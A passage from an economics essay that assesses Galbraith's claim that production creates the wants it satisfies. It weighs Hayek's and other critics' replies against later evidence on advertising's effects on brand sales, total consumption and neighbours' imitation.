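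This argument is simpler than Galbraith's and avoids everything that Hayek attacked. But it relies on the comparison between different times that economists had ruled out and that Galbraith had conceded he could not prove. Crosland dismissed the economists' objection because he thought a judgment that nearly everyone would share did not need theorists' approval.

He was probably right about most goods, but the words "in general" matter because some new goods are trivial and others are important. We can't use a common-sense judgment about output as a whole to identify the trivial ones. The United States was already rich when it licensed the first polio vaccine in 1955, yet the vaccine was more than a marginal comfort to parents who had kept their children away from swimming pools every summer for fear of polio.

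Crosland then raised his own objection, that more American output might do little for Americans but a great deal for people in Asia, Africa and South America. He expected Galbraith to reply that politics limited foreign aid, so a larger output would not increase it. Crosland thought this was true at the time but not a sufficient answer, since Galbraith spent much of the book proposing to change political attitudes. If Americans became willing to give the extra output away, as wheat for India, steel for Indonesia and machinery for Ghana, he argued, the case for producing as much as possible would be as strong as it had been a century before.

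Crosland thinks Galbraith's conclusion holds only if we treat the United States in isolation. Crosland's objection, which is not about where wants come from, is that the urgency of production depends on who gets the goods, because the same ton of wheat can do much more good in one country than in another.

### Did Galbraith mean that learned wants matter less?

Two historians of economic thought have defended Galbraith by denying that he held the view Hayek attacked. Their defences are quite different, and one historian rejects the other's.

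Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, argues that Galbraith ranked wants by their urgency, not by whether they began inside the person. Galbraith thought all wants were products of social life, so he could not have divided them into inner and outer wants. He would say that a house is more urgent than a second car, although people learn from others to want both. Chirat therefore considers Hayek's criticism largely irrelevant.

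This fits much of the book, including Galbraith's defence of wants with frivolous origins, but not his phrase "original with himself". In chapter 10 he says that the dry roof did more for his poor man than the eccentric loafers did later, and he doesn't ask where either want came from.

Chirat's reading also makes chapter 11 less important. If Galbraith could rank wants by urgency all along, he hardly needed the dependence effect and could have taken Crosland's shorter route. Chirat doesn't object to Galbraith making such judgments openly. He says Galbraith broke with the logic of welfare economics, the branch that judges economic results by people's preferences, and later told the American Economic Association in his presidential address that economists could not keep value judgments out of their work. Galbraith may well have come to believe this, but it gives up the hope of beating economists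 on their own terms, and he introduces the argument of chapter 11 as a way to do that.

Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, tries to defend that hope. He treats a contrived want as misinformation about one's own preferences. Suppose a man would rather have two more weeks of holiday each year than a new convertible. Advertisers convince him that he prefers the convertible, and he works through his holidays to pay for it. He has acted on a false belief about himself, and when he gets the car he is no nearer to what he actually prefers.

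If this is what Galbraith meant, Hayek's examples of readers and pupils do not count against Galbraith's argument. A pupil who has learned to enjoy poetry is not mistaken about enjoying it. The teacher did not deceive him and may even have helped him discover something he preferred.

Douglas's larger aim is to rescue Pigou's argument for redistributing wealth. Pigou held that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total satisfaction, because the poor man gets more out of it. Critics replied that nobody can compare the satisfactions of two people. Douglas answers that no comparison is needed if the rich man would have spent the pound on something he did not really prefer, because he then loses nothing by giving it up and the poor man gains. Douglas admits that an actual transfer would probably deprive the rich man of some real satisfactions too, but he does not think this a serious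 difficulty.

I think the problem is more serious than that. Once the rich man loses something real, we have to ask whether the poor man gains more, which is the comparison Douglas hoped to avoid. His argument avoids it only for the part of the rich man's spending that rests on a mistake, and a tax collector can't take that part and leave the rest.

Chirat rejects Douglas's reading on historical grounds. The reading makes Galbraith compatible with ordinary welfare economics, which Chirat thinks Galbraith was trying to break with. People can be misinformed about their preferences only if those preferences are settled, whereas Galbraith believed that society and producers keep changing what people prefer. Chirat adds that the interpretation was already available in the 1930s, when one economist in a debate about imperfect competition treated irrational preferences between brands as a lack of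 knowledge. Galbraith wrote on the same subject in 1938 and did not take up the suggestion.

Chapter 11 gives some support to each of them. Galbraith says that advertising exists to "bring into being wants that previously did not exist", which is hard to describe as misinforming people about wants they already have. But a page later he says that advertisers succeed only with people who "do not already know what they want", which sounds very like Douglas's view.

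Chirat gives the better account of the chapter as a whole, though Douglas describes something that surely happens to some buyers. Douglas's reading covers the man who drives his convertible home and finds he would rather have had the holiday, but not the man who comes to love convertibles and enjoys them for the rest of his life. The second man's tastes have changed, and he has no false belief to correct. Douglas's reading also makes it irrelevant that the producer was the one who misled the buyer, since a friend with bad judgment could have done the same harm. It therefore drops the circle between production and wants that made Galbraith's argument interesting.

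### The verdict on the origin claim

Neither defence tries to show that a learned want matters less, and I do not think anyone could. Hayek's examples are enough to refute that claim. A person can enjoy novels for sixty years, and her pleasure is the same whether or not she learned the taste from an aunt.

An innate want can also be unimportant. A liking for sweet things is about as innate as any want we have, but a fourth biscuit is still not important. It is also hard to divide a person's wants into innate and learned ones. Everyone is born with hunger, but a person who wants lunch usually wants a particular food, such as rye bread or noodles, that other people taught him to like. If learning made a want less urgent, his desire for noodles would be less urgent than his hunger, even though he satisfies both with the same bowl.

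Someone may still object to how a person acquired a taste, for instance if a seller lied to him. That objection is to the lie, so it is narrower than the origin claim, which applies to everything that people learn from each other.

### Does literature refute the circularity claim?

Hayek thinks his examples refute the whole argument. He asks whether Galbraith must say that nobody can defend the production of literature as satisfying a want, since the production itself provokes the demand. He expects readers to find this absurd. But Galbraith could accept it without weakening his argument, because it rules out only one defence of literature.

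A shop could have a machine at its door that gives every passer-by a strong desire to own a green button, which the shop sells for a penny. Everyone buys one, the desire goes away, and nobody thinks about the buttons again. The shop has created a want and satisfied it completely, as a novelist does. If satisfying a want were enough to justify creating it, the shop would be as easy to justify as the novelist.

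A reader gets something from *Emma* besides the end of her desire to read it, while the buyer of a green button gets only the end of a desire. A strict believer in consumer sovereignty might still say that the shop does a little good, because it satisfies wants. That would imply that the shop could do more good by passing more people through the machine, and that a town with a machine on every corner would be better still. I doubt Hayek would have wanted to say this.

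In the earlier notation, we can defend the whole process only if S(q + Δ, a) is greater than S(q, 0), meaning that people are better off with both the want and the thing than with neither. This is very likely true of literature and false of the buttons, although people buy both.

Immunisation works the same way. Suppose a health department's campaign leads 90% of parents to want the injection and prevents the deaths of 200 children. The deaths prevented are a good defence of the campaign, whereas the parents' demand is a poor one because the campaign created it. The example refutes the claim that a want is less important because it was learned. If anything, it supports the claim that satisfying a want can't justify the activity that created it.

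Hayek's choice of example suggests that he was relying on more than demand. He calls the arts the "highest products of human endeavor" and asks whether it is not absurd to rate them low. If he had written about chewing gum, fewer readers would have seen the absurdity. Readers agree with him about Jane Austen because they already think her novels are good, not because many people buy them. Hayek's argument depends as much as Galbraith's on judging some goods to be better than others, which economists had declined to do since Marshall.

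Galbraith is left with a narrower conclusion than he wanted. The circularity claim removes one argument for producing more cars, which is that people want them. It does not show that the cars are worthless or that schools matter more. To show either, he has to say something about cars and schools themselves. His claim about welfare is also weakened by the example of literature, where production created new wants and people were better off for it. More production can therefore raise welfare even in a rich society. But one such case does not show that it always does, so Galbraith's cautious version, that welfare "may be the same", still stands.

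Hayek's example also brings out an ambiguity in the circularity claim, although he did not mention it. Galbraith doesn't say how large a process he means by the process that satisfies a want. English fiction as a whole certainly created the taste it satisfies, but C. P. Snow and his publisher mostly did not, since Snow's readers had learned to like novels from Austen and Trollope, who died before Snow was born.

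Over fifty years, the car industry as a whole taught Americans to want cars, but a firm that brings out a new model finds them wanting cars already. If this long, collective process makes production circular, then almost everything in a civilised society is circular, including the schools that Galbraith wanted to build. His account of advertising needs the production of individual firms to be circular, which it is only when a firm can give its customers a want that they would not otherwise have had. The account therefore depends on how much power individual producers have over their customers.

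## Can producers decide what people will want?

Hayek's second objection, in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, is that Galbraith suggests producers determine wants but never says so outright. Galbraith says that wants depend on production, that they are its "fruits", or that production creates them. These phrases easily lead readers to picture a firm deciding what its customers will want, and Galbraith does not have to defend that claim because he has not made it. Hayek could not tell whether Galbraith had confused himself or was being skilfully ambiguous.

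Hayek grants that wants can depend on production, but he denies that a particular producer can deliberately determine what a particular consumer will want. Suppose a woman sees a bicycle in a shop window and wants it. Her want depends on production, since she could hardly want a bicycle if nobody made them. But the manufacturer did not decide that she would want one, and she might have walked past.

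### One influence among many

Hayek says that when people have no firm habits, they look at what their neighbours do and at what shops, catalogues and advertisements offer, and then choose what they like best. In his account, every producer tries to sway them, but how far any one succeeds depends on what the others do and on many other influences.

A piano maker may advertise for years to a family that also sees advertisements for televisions, hears a neighbour praise his boat, and has a grandmother who thinks music lessons are a waste of money. The piano maker has some effect on what the family wants but, as Hayek puts it, cannot "in any real sense" determine it, and the family still chooses among all the offers.

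Hayek then concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. This is surprising, because in his defence of literature he argued that a taste is no less important for having come from other people. He does not explain why it should matter that the other person was a producer who planned it. Perhaps he thought that when one producer deliberately determines a consumer's wants, the consumer is no longer choosing in the way that makes his choices deserve respect.

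Whatever his reason, the concession makes this part of his reply depend on facts about the market. He states some of them and assumes others:

1. Several producers compete to influence the same person, and none of them has most of the influence.
2. They do not coordinate, so they pull him in different directions.
3. He also learns from people whose tastes the same producer has not shaped.
4. He can choose among offers that really differ.
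5. No producer can aim its efforts well enough to give a chosen person the want it intends.

Hayek thought that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of his fellows would soon offset the harm. That is plausible if his fellows have been listening to different producers, but if they have all been listening to the same one, their example reinforces its message. Suppose an advertisement persuades 100 people, and each person persuaded then persuades half a person more on average. The 100 bring in 50, the 50 bring in 25, and so on, until about 200 people want the product. Hayek mentions that persuaded consumers influence the rest, but he treats this only as a check on producers, when it can also help them persuade more people.

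Hayek's test is also stricter than Galbraith's argument requires. Suppose 20 households in 100 want a dishwasher, and after a campaign 30 do. The firm has not determined anyone's want in Hayek's sense, since 70 households ignored the campaign. But ten households have a want they would not otherwise have had, and the circularity claim applies to the ten dishwashers they buy. Galbraith only needs producers to be a cause of wants, and a cause need not affect everyone. The importance of his argument does depend heavily on the size of the effect. If the campaign had persuaded only one household in 100, the argument would still be sound, but it would apply to very few dishwashers.

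### Rothbard and the blue cleanser

In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard goes further than Hayek and denies that advertising can create a want at all, because each person must himself adopt the ideas and values he acts on. He also asks how Galbraith managed to resist advertisements and write a book denouncing them if they determine what people do.

The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks advertising works on everybody, but it does not show that advertising creates no wants. A man who takes up smoking after a cigarette campaign has adopted the habit himself, but he might never have done so without the campaign.

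Rothbard's argument from costs is better. He asks why a business should spend money creating a want when it could serve one that people already have. If consumers dislike scrubbing, a firm can make a cleanser that needs no scrubbing and tell them about it. To sell them a blue cleanser, it would have to spend heavily on convincing them that a cleanser ought to be the colour of the sky. Rothbard thinks this explains why companies were spending more and more on market research, since a firm that could create any want would not need to ask people what they wanted. Such a firm would also never make a loss or go bankrupt. He quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises, who doubted that any advertising could have saved the candlemakers from the electric bulb.

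Bankruptcies and failed products show that a firm cannot sell whatever it chooses to make, but producers may still have a good deal of influence over buyers. The electric bulb was so much better than the candle that no advertising campaign could have made candles as appealing. Buyers choosing between two similar cars have much less reason to resist a good advertisement.

Market research is more ambiguous than Rothbard allows. A company can use it to find out what people want and then make that, but also to find out which appeals work on them. Galbraith opened his later chapter on managing demand with a passage from *Fortune* about the drug and toiletries company Bristol-Myers. The company usually began with consumer testing, then identified a marketing opportunity and formed some idea of the advertising, and only then asked its laboratories for a product to match. Rothbard could say that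 the company was finding out what people wanted before it made anything, while Galbraith could say that it had begun planning the advertising before it had a product.

Rothbard also points out that shoppers, unlike voters, can test what they have been told. If a cleanser advertised as needing no rubbing still needs it, they will not buy it again. Trying a product is a good way to check claims about what it does but a poor way to check the want itself, because a customer who has come to care about having a blue cleanser will get the color they wanted.

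### The revised sequence

In 1967 Galbraith gave a reason why a firm might choose the course that Rothbard thought irrational. Once a company has built a factory for one product, switching to another is expensive, so it may cost less to change customers' minds.

Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, argues that modern technology normally requires a large firm to commit capital and specialists years before it sells anything. Ford, for instance, produced the first Mustang about three and a half years after deciding to make it. Large firms therefore want to know what price they will get, so they avoid competing on price. But a steady price is little use if customers may not buy, and it makes sales less stable because the firm gives up price cuts as a way to stop sales from falling. Large firms therefore try to manage how much people buy as well.

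Galbraith contrasted two accounts of whether consumers or firms decide what gets made. In what he called the accepted sequence, consumers form their preferences and firms respond to them. In the revised sequence, as his son, the economist James K. Galbraith, explains in a foreword to the book, large firms start from what technology makes possible, do market research and decide what they would like to make. Their advertising and consumer-finance departments then make sure that people buy it.

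Galbraith applied the revised sequence only to what he called the planning system, the large corporations that plan in this way. The political theorist Ralph Miliband, reviewing the book in 1968, put the number of dominant companies at five or six hundred. Galbraith said the accepted sequence still held outside the planning system, for example among farmers and small shops.

Galbraith also counted much more than advertising as management of demand. Firms design products, change models and choose packaging to give salesmen something to talk about, which is why so many advertisements call a product new. He wrote that the shift of decisions from the consumer to the firm was "by no means complete", but that economists should not dismiss something as unimportant because it was imperfect. In 1970 he added that he needed to show only that consumers' behaviour broadly conformed to what producers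 needed and intended.

With these qualifications, Galbraith is not claiming that producers "determine" wants, which is the claim Hayek attacks. The qualifications also make Galbraith's thesis hard to test, because any failed product a critic cites counts as one of the exceptions he allowed for.

### What a firm does when sales slip

The exception critics cited most was the Edsel, a car on which Ford lost a lot of money in the late 1950s. Galbraith conceded that it showed planning did not work perfectly, but said the Edsel was famous because such failures were so rare. Normally, he thought, a firm with slipping sales tries a new sales method, advertising strategy, design or even product until something works, and its rivals do the same. Each gains or loses a little for a time, but all keep a fairly reliable share of the market, except companies such as Packard and Studebaker that could not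 afford to keep redesigning their cars.

This is a believable description of the car industry, but it does little to support the revised sequence. A firm that changes its product until people buy it is responding to its customers, as the accepted sequence predicts. Ford does this if it drops an unpopular grille and sales recover. If it instead keeps the grille and persuades people to like it, it has changed what they want. Galbraith counts both as finding a new selling formula, so we can't tell from steady sales which of them happened.

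### Solow and Friedman ask for evidence

In a 1967 review of Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* in *The Public Interest*, the MIT economist Robert Solow asked whether salesmanship had freed the large corporation from the market test and given it decisive influence over its own revenue. He thought this was a hard question for anyone who insists on evidence. Galbraith offered none, Solow wrote, and "perhaps that is why he states his conclusion so confidently and so often". Friedman's *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease* (1977) reprints parts of the review.

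Solow also thought that Galbraith had generalised from too few companies. Giant corporations dominated manufacturing and public utilities but mattered much less in trade and services, which seemed likely to grow. Economists had noticed companies like General Motors before Galbraith did, and the economy consisted neither entirely of such companies nor entirely of family farms. Yet when the argument continued the next year, Solow (1968), in *The truth further refined*, described himself as politically biased in Galbraith's favour.

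Milton Friedman, an opponent of Galbraith, lectured on him in London in 1976. He said that economists had studied advertising more closely since *The Affluent Society* and that their work tended to show that much advertising informs people rather than persuades them. In his view, even a firm that sets out to persuade does best to find out what the public wants, make it, and tell people it is available. This repeats Rothbard's argument from costs, and Friedman names no study of advertising to support it.

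He did cite another economist's tests of the wider thesis, those of Harold Demsetz. If large firms could manage their markets, their income and profits should be steadier than those of other firms. Demsetz looked for this steadiness among firms of the kind Galbraith described and did not find it. The result counts against Galbraith's picture of secure corporate planning. It is weaker evidence about wants, since a firm's profits also vary with wages, the price of steel and much else unrelated to its power over customers.

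Friedman then asked why Galbraith held his view so firmly without evidence. He compared Galbraith to the Tory Radicals of nineteenth-century England, who believed that an aristocracy should look after the masses. Friedman said Galbraith had to believe that producers create wants, or his case for letting intellectuals lead would fail. If self-interested businessmen have created the public's tastes, those tastes deserve no respect, and wiser people may try to create better ones. Friedman may be right about Galbraith, but this does not bear on whether producers create wants. He told a questioner after the lecture that an argument may be right or wrong whatever the motives of the person who makes it.

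Some of the material printed with the lecture damages Galbraith's case more than the lecture does. The British economist James Meade accepted that large firms try to mould and control consumers' tastes, but said failures less dramatic than the Edsel were common. Frank McFadzean, an executive at Shell, wrote that none of his company's forecasts had ever been right. He also recalled that after the war people had confidently expected Britain to produce 220 million tons of coal a year. The National Coal Board was about as large and as free of domestic rivals as a planning organisation could be, but it could not stop customers from switching to cheaper and more convenient fuels.

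Economists could accept a weaker version of Galbraith's thesis fairly easily. A reviewer of the second edition observed in The New York Review of Books in 1972 that most of them had long admitted that advertising, along with price and quality, helps determine what shoppers buy. They refused to conclude from this that producers are sovereign.

### Brands, products and total spending

When Galbraith and his critics argue about whether advertising "works", they often mean different effects. A soap company may win customers from another soap company. The car industry may persuade people to spend money on cars instead of pianos. Or sellers as a whole may persuade people to save less or work longer hours so that they can consume more.

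| What selling effort changes | Example | Total private consumption |
|---|---|---|
| The brand | A family buys one soap instead of another | Unchanged |
| The product | A family buys a car instead of a piano and holidays | Unchanged |
| The total | A father works Saturdays to pay for a second car | Higher |

In his note on competitive advertising, Galbraith had already denied that rivalry between sellers leaves wants unchanged. He gave his reason in 1967, arguing that if advertising can move buyers between sellers, it must also move them between products, and so increase the revenue of everyone who advertises. He added that even if the United States had only one car manufacturer and no imports, that company would still have to work at managing demand.

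The point about a single manufacturer is sensible, because a monopolist in cars still competes with sellers of pianos and holidays. But the "must" is too strong, since rival soap campaigns may cancel each other out. If incomes and savings stay the same, advertisers as a group can gain only what other sellers lose. For example, car makers may take revenue from piano makers, but total consumption does not rise.

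Galbraith's argument in *The New Industrial State* mainly requires firms to have power over which brands and products people buy, since a car company can plan if people reliably spend a certain share of their income on its cars. He recognised that a reliable share was not enough to keep the company's sales steady. If households always spend a tenth of their income on cars, and incomes fall by 20 per cent, spending on cars falls by 20 per cent too. He therefore thought that large firms relied on the government to keep up total spending. In a June 1967 review in The New York Review of Books, the economist Robert Heilbroner summarised the arrangement as one in which firms manage demand for their products through advertising and the government supports total demand through its policies.

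The welfare claim in *The Affluent Society* requires that, without producers' selling efforts, people would have been content with fewer goods overall. If advertising only moves people between brands or products, a family would otherwise have bought a different soap, or a piano and holidays instead of a car, and we could still defend a large output by pointing to wants that no advertiser had created.

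Galbraith's argument about schools requires a slightly different claim, that advertising makes people want private goods at the expense of public ones. Voters could then choose more cars and fewer teachers even if total output stayed the same. Evidence that General Motors can take customers from Ford would not establish this either.

Hayek's reply is strongest on the points that Galbraith's argument depends on least. Producers do work against each other when they promote rival brands and, to some extent, different products. But soap companies, car companies and piano makers all want people to buy things, and none of them encourages people to want less. Their efforts can therefore add up to a greater overall desire to buy, even though nobody coordinates them. Smog built up over Los Angeles in the same way, although no single driver could determine the state of the air.

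The effects of advertisements may not add up as exhaust fumes do. People may grow tired of advertisements, or spend what they had always meant to spend. If all advertising stopped, families might work fewer hours and vote for better schools, as Galbraith's argument requires, or they might work as much as before and buy different things. Hayek's argument that no single producer controls what people want is no reason to expect one result more than the other.

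## What does the evidence show about advertising, imitation and satisfaction?

No rich country has stopped all advertising to test whether families would buy less, so economists have studied national statistics, in which advertising and consumption rise and fall together. *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Molinari and Turino, 2018) found that in the United States from 1976 to 2006, advertising grew in booms, shrank in recessions, and fluctuated more than twice as much as national output.

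Galbraith claimed a "broad empirical relationship" between what firms spend on producing consumer goods and what they spend on creating the desire for them. That relationship could arise even if advertising created no wants. Many firms set their advertising budget as a percentage of past revenue, so if people buy more cars for any reason, car makers will soon advertise more.

### Which comes first, the advertising or the spending?

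One way to separate cause from effect is to check which changes first. The usual test is named after the economist Clive Granger. Advertising causes consumption, in Granger's sense, if past advertising and past consumption together forecast consumption better than past consumption alone. The test can mislead. Toy makers advertise in November because they expect people to buy toys in December, so their advertising would help to forecast the sales even if it caused none of them.

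The early results conflicted. In 1972 Lester Taylor and Daniel Weiserbs concluded that advertising raises total consumption, using a method Taylor had developed with Houthakker in the work Galbraith cited. In a book published the same year, Richard Schmalensee found no support for that conclusion. Granger, Ashley and Schmalensee (1980), in an earlier paper also called *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, tested how well rival models forecast data not used to build them. Using quarterly American data for 1957 to 1975, they found signs that consumption might affect advertising, but no good evidence that advertising affected consumption.

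Jung and Seldon (1995), in *The macroeconomic relationship between advertising and consumption*, describe weaknesses on both sides. Taylor and Weiserbs used annual data, although most of an advertisement's effect fades within a year, so their figures may be of little use in determining whether advertising or consumption moved first. Granger and his co-authors combined raw consumption figures with seasonally adjusted advertising figures, which can distort a test of this kind. Jung and Seldon repeated the test with newer techniques and found that advertising and consumption influence each other.

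In a companion paper, *The Length of the Effect of Aggregate Advertising on Aggregate Consumption*, Seldon and Jung (1995) found that the effects of advertising between 1947 and 1988 seemed to last nine years. This is hard to believe because, on Molinari and Turino's estimates, advertising loses about half its force in a year, which would leave less than 1% after nine. An effect this long suggests that Seldon and Jung measured something else that changes slowly, such as incomes.

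Two later studies support Galbraith. *Galbraith on Advertising, Credit, and Consumption* (Lamdin, 2008) reports that advertising and consumer credit both had sizeable positive effects on American consumption. *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption* (Marattin, 2008) uses quarterly Italian data from 1980 to 2000 and estimates that 10% more advertising raised consumption by about 0.3% at first and 1.6% in the long run.

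Marattin's long-run figure looks too large. Italian firms spent less than 1% of their sales on advertising around 2000. If that share also held for his period, 10% more advertising would have cost less than 0.1% of consumption and raised consumption by 1.6%, so each extra euro of advertising would have brought in about eighteen euros of spending. Part of the influence probably ran the other way, from spending to advertising.

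The figure for Italian firms comes from Wang and Gambaro's *The Relationship between Advertising and Consumption* (2023), which studied 27 sectors in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2006. Looking at sectors let them test whether, for example, more advertising by drinks companies led people to buy more drinks. They found that a sector's past sales affected its advertising, but its past advertising had no significant effect on its sales. They conclude that advertisements mainly move customers between brands in the same sector.

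If Wang and Gambaro are right, the result supports Hayek's picture of producers who pull consumers in different directions and largely cancel out each other's influence. It would also damage Galbraith's argument about cars and schools, since advertising that did not increase spending on cars could hardly have taken money from schools. But Wang and Gambaro's data are annual, like those of Taylor and Weiserbs, so advertising could have greatly increased sales in the year it ran and still show little effect on the next year's. They also had no natural experiment in which advertising changed for reasons unrelated to demand.

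### An economy with the advertisements taken out

Molinari and Turino built a mathematical model of the American economy, fitted it to quarterly data, and compared it with a version in which advertising is banned.

In their model, a household enjoys only the part of its consumption c that exceeds a threshold B, so its satisfaction depends on c − B. Advertising raises the threshold and makes the household dissatisfied with what it already has. If all firms advertise equally,

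B = (1 − γ)g,

where g measures the force of each firm's accumulated advertising, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that force that rivals' advertising cancels. If γ is 1, soap companies take customers from each other and nobody wants more soap. If γ is 0, nothing cancels and every campaign adds to what people want in total.

They estimated γ at 0.593, which means rivalry cancels about 59% of the effect. The plausible range was 0.35 to 0.82, so if the model is right, rivalry does not cancel the effect completely. The next table gives the long-run difference advertising makes in the model.

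| | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +6.8% | +0.4% to +17.3% |
| Hours worked | +11.0% | +1.6% to +25.3% |
| Hourly wage | −2.5% | −6.3% to −0.3% |

People in the model work longer to buy more, like the father who worked Saturdays to pay for a second car. Their wages fall slightly as they offer more labour, so they gain less in goods than they give up in hours. Molinari and Turino cite separate British and American studies to support this cycle of working and spending, and consider their own results consistent with Galbraith's conjecture.

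This is the best estimate we have for the claim Galbraith most needs, that selling effort raises total consumption. The estimate ranges from almost no effect to more than a sixth of all consumption, and it depends on the model. Molinari and Turino assumed that advertising makes people dissatisfied by raising their threshold for satisfaction, and used the data to estimate how much of that dissatisfaction remains after competition. They calculate that households are worse off with advertising than without it, which is not very surprising given that assumption. A model in which people learned about useful products from advertisements might have fitted the same data and given a much more favourable result.

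### What television does for a brand

Economists can measure the effect of advertising much better for a single brand, because a brand's advertising varies from city to city and week to week. They usually report an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated advertising elasticities for 288 established American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, using sales from more than 12,000 shops between 2010 and 2014. Firms advertise where and when they expect people to buy, so the study relied on variation created by the way television stations sell time. Advertisers buy most of their time in bulk months ahead and later have to take the slots that remain, so the exact week in which an advertisement appears in a given city is partly an accident. After allowing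 for differences between shops, seasons and months, Shapiro and his co-authors treated the remaining variation as close to random.

The median elasticity was 0.014, which means that doubling a typical brand's television advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. The average was higher, at 0.023. For two thirds of the brands, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Comparing counties on either side of a border between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising, gave almost the same results.

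Without the adjustments for shops, seasons and months, the median would have been 0.030, about twice as high. *Leveraging Large Scale Granular Single Source Data for TV Advertising* (2025) reports that simple estimates also overstated elasticities, by 55%, in data linking what households watch to what they buy. Both results are reasons to distrust the national correlations, which are much harder to correct.

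Shapiro and his co-authors report lower estimates than most earlier studies. Surveys of published studies had put the average long-run elasticity above 0.15, but researchers may have been more likely to publish large effects. A better comparison is a set of experiments from the 1980s, in which researchers randomly varied the advertisements shown to cable television households. The average elasticity for established products in those experiments was 0.05.

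These numbers support Hayek's claim that a producer cannot determine what a particular consumer will want. A firm that has to double its advertising to sell 1% more has very little control over consumers. A large advertising budget does not show that the advertising has a large effect. For more than 80% of the brands, the advertising in an average week cost more than it earned. If the manufacturer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, the median brand got back about 12 cents for each dollar it spent on advertising. Firms may keep spending because their managers overestimate the effect, or because admitting that the advertising lost money would damage a manager's career.

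The result also weakens the argument of some of Galbraith's critics. Rothbard thought a business would not waste money creating a want when it could serve an existing one. But many businesses evidently do waste money on advertising, so we cannot infer what advertising does by assuming that firms spend sensibly.

Galbraith still has two good replies. First, the study covered only established brands, and Shapiro and his co-authors warn that their findings may not apply to new products. Galbraith thought advertising mattered most when a firm launched something new. Second, the study's elasticities measure the effect of small changes in advertising. People who have watched cola advertisements since childhood may ignore the next one, but that does not show how much cola they would drink if nobody had ever advertised it.

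### A thousand extra boxes of cereal

A careful experiment could show that an advertising campaign sold 1,000 extra boxes of a breakfast cereal without showing how the campaign affected the people who bought them.

Some of the 1,000 buyers may have already wanted a cereal with less sugar and learned from the advertisement that this one had less, so their wants did not change. Others may have cared little which cereal they ate and bought this one instead of a rival brand because they had seen the box on television that morning. Others may have come to care about something that had not mattered to them before, such as whether athletes eat the cereal. Only this last group acquired a new taste. An elasticity is calculated from the number of boxes sold, so it would be the same whichever group the buyers belonged to. The groups can also overlap, since someone may leave a rival brand because he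 has learned about the sugar.

The sales of rival brands would help to show how many customers switched, though not why they did. *Advertising, Brand Preferences, and Market Structures*, a study of competition between brands, cites Wesley Hartmann and Daniel Klapper's finding that Super Bowl advertisements considerably increased demand for a brand of soda, but that much of the gain disappeared if two major brands both advertised. Much of what each company could gain by advertising alone was evidently business that its rival could win back by advertising too.

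Who responds to an advertisement also suggests how it works. A person who eats a cereal every week already knows what it is, so if regular buyers respond most, the advertisement is probably not informing them. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Ads as Cues*, found this pattern in 20 heavily advertised categories of goods that differ little from brand to brand. Their explanation is that an advertisement reminds people of something they already buy, and may also remind them of similar products, including those of other firms. If most such advertisements work this way, they remind people of wants they already had, rather than informing them or giving them new tastes.

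Economists have also proposed that people may buy an advertised product partly for the prestige the advertisement gives it. *J.K. Galbraith's Challenge to the Accepted Sequence* calls this the complementary view. It holds that consumers have always valued prestige and that the advertisement changes how much of it a watch or a car provides, without changing their underlying tastes. Galbraith would say the firm had created a want for the watch, and a defender of the complementary view would say the firm had improved the watch, but both could predict the same sales.

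Even an increase in total spending does not prove that anyone's tastes have changed. In *Political Advertising, Expectations, and Household Consumption*, Couture, Smit and Zamarripa compared areas on either side of the borders between American media markets. They found that households' weekly spending on nondurable goods rose by 0.24% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to political advertisements with a positive message about the economy. These advertisements offered nothing for sale, so the natural explanation is that people expected better times and felt able to spend more on things they already wanted.

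A researcher would need to rule out all of this to show that an advertisement had changed someone's tastes. She could tell everyone the facts about the product, remind everyone that it exists, and then see whether those who had watched the advertisement still chose it more often months later. None of the sales studies above does that. Shapiro and his co-authors designed their measure to capture an advertisement's whole effect on later purchases, whatever the reason for it. That is sensible for a firm that wants to know whether its advertising pays, but testing Galbraith's claim that advertising creates new wants also requires knowing why the advertisement affected purchases.

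### The neighbour's BMW

Imitation is just as hard to study as advertising. Neighbours often buy similar cars, but they also tend to have similar incomes and tastes and to live near the same car dealers. The Dutch Postcode Lottery solves most of this problem. Each week it draws a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the people in it who bought tickets. A Dutch postal code covers only about twenty addresses, so the winners live close to neighbours who bought no ticket and won nothing. Since the draw is random, any difference between those neighbours and similar households elsewhere ought to come from living near winners.

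*The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) examines what both groups bought after a lottery win. The winners were mostly prudent. They spent their extra money mainly on cars and other durable goods, and the vast majority turned the BMW into cash. Their neighbours reacted surprisingly strongly, given that they had received nothing. According to an earlier draft that the economist Chris Blattman quoted on his blog, having a next-door neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by almost 7 percentage points and made its main car half a year newer on average.

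This is good evidence for passive want creation. It supports Galbraith's remark that one man's consumption becomes his neighbour's wish. No car company had planned for these particular families to want cars, so the wants arose without active want creation. Hayek could accept the finding just as easily, since he never denied that people learn their wants from others.

The study is weaker evidence of why the neighbours wanted cars. In a working paper, *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (2008), Kuhn and his co-authors found effects on two kinds of spending, cars and renovations to the outside of the house. Both are easy to see from the street, as we would expect if people were trying to keep up with their neighbours, but also if they were learning from them. Rivalry is the more natural explanation for the cars because Dutch families already knew about cars, though some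 may have learned from a neighbour how pleasant a newer one would be.

The result allows a rough check on Galbraith's squirrel wheel, which stays in one place only if each satisfied want creates exactly one more. Suppose that a win puts one better car on the street and that the winner has a neighbour on each side. If each neighbour becomes 7 percentage points more likely to buy a car, the winner's car leads to about 0.14 further purchases. Those purchases might in turn influence other neighbours, bringing the total to about 0.16. Imitation this strong makes people want more, but it falls far short of cancelling what they gain. The calculation covers only cars, next-door neighbours and six months. Colleagues or relatives may matter more than the people next door, but some of the neighbours may only have bought a car sooner than planned.

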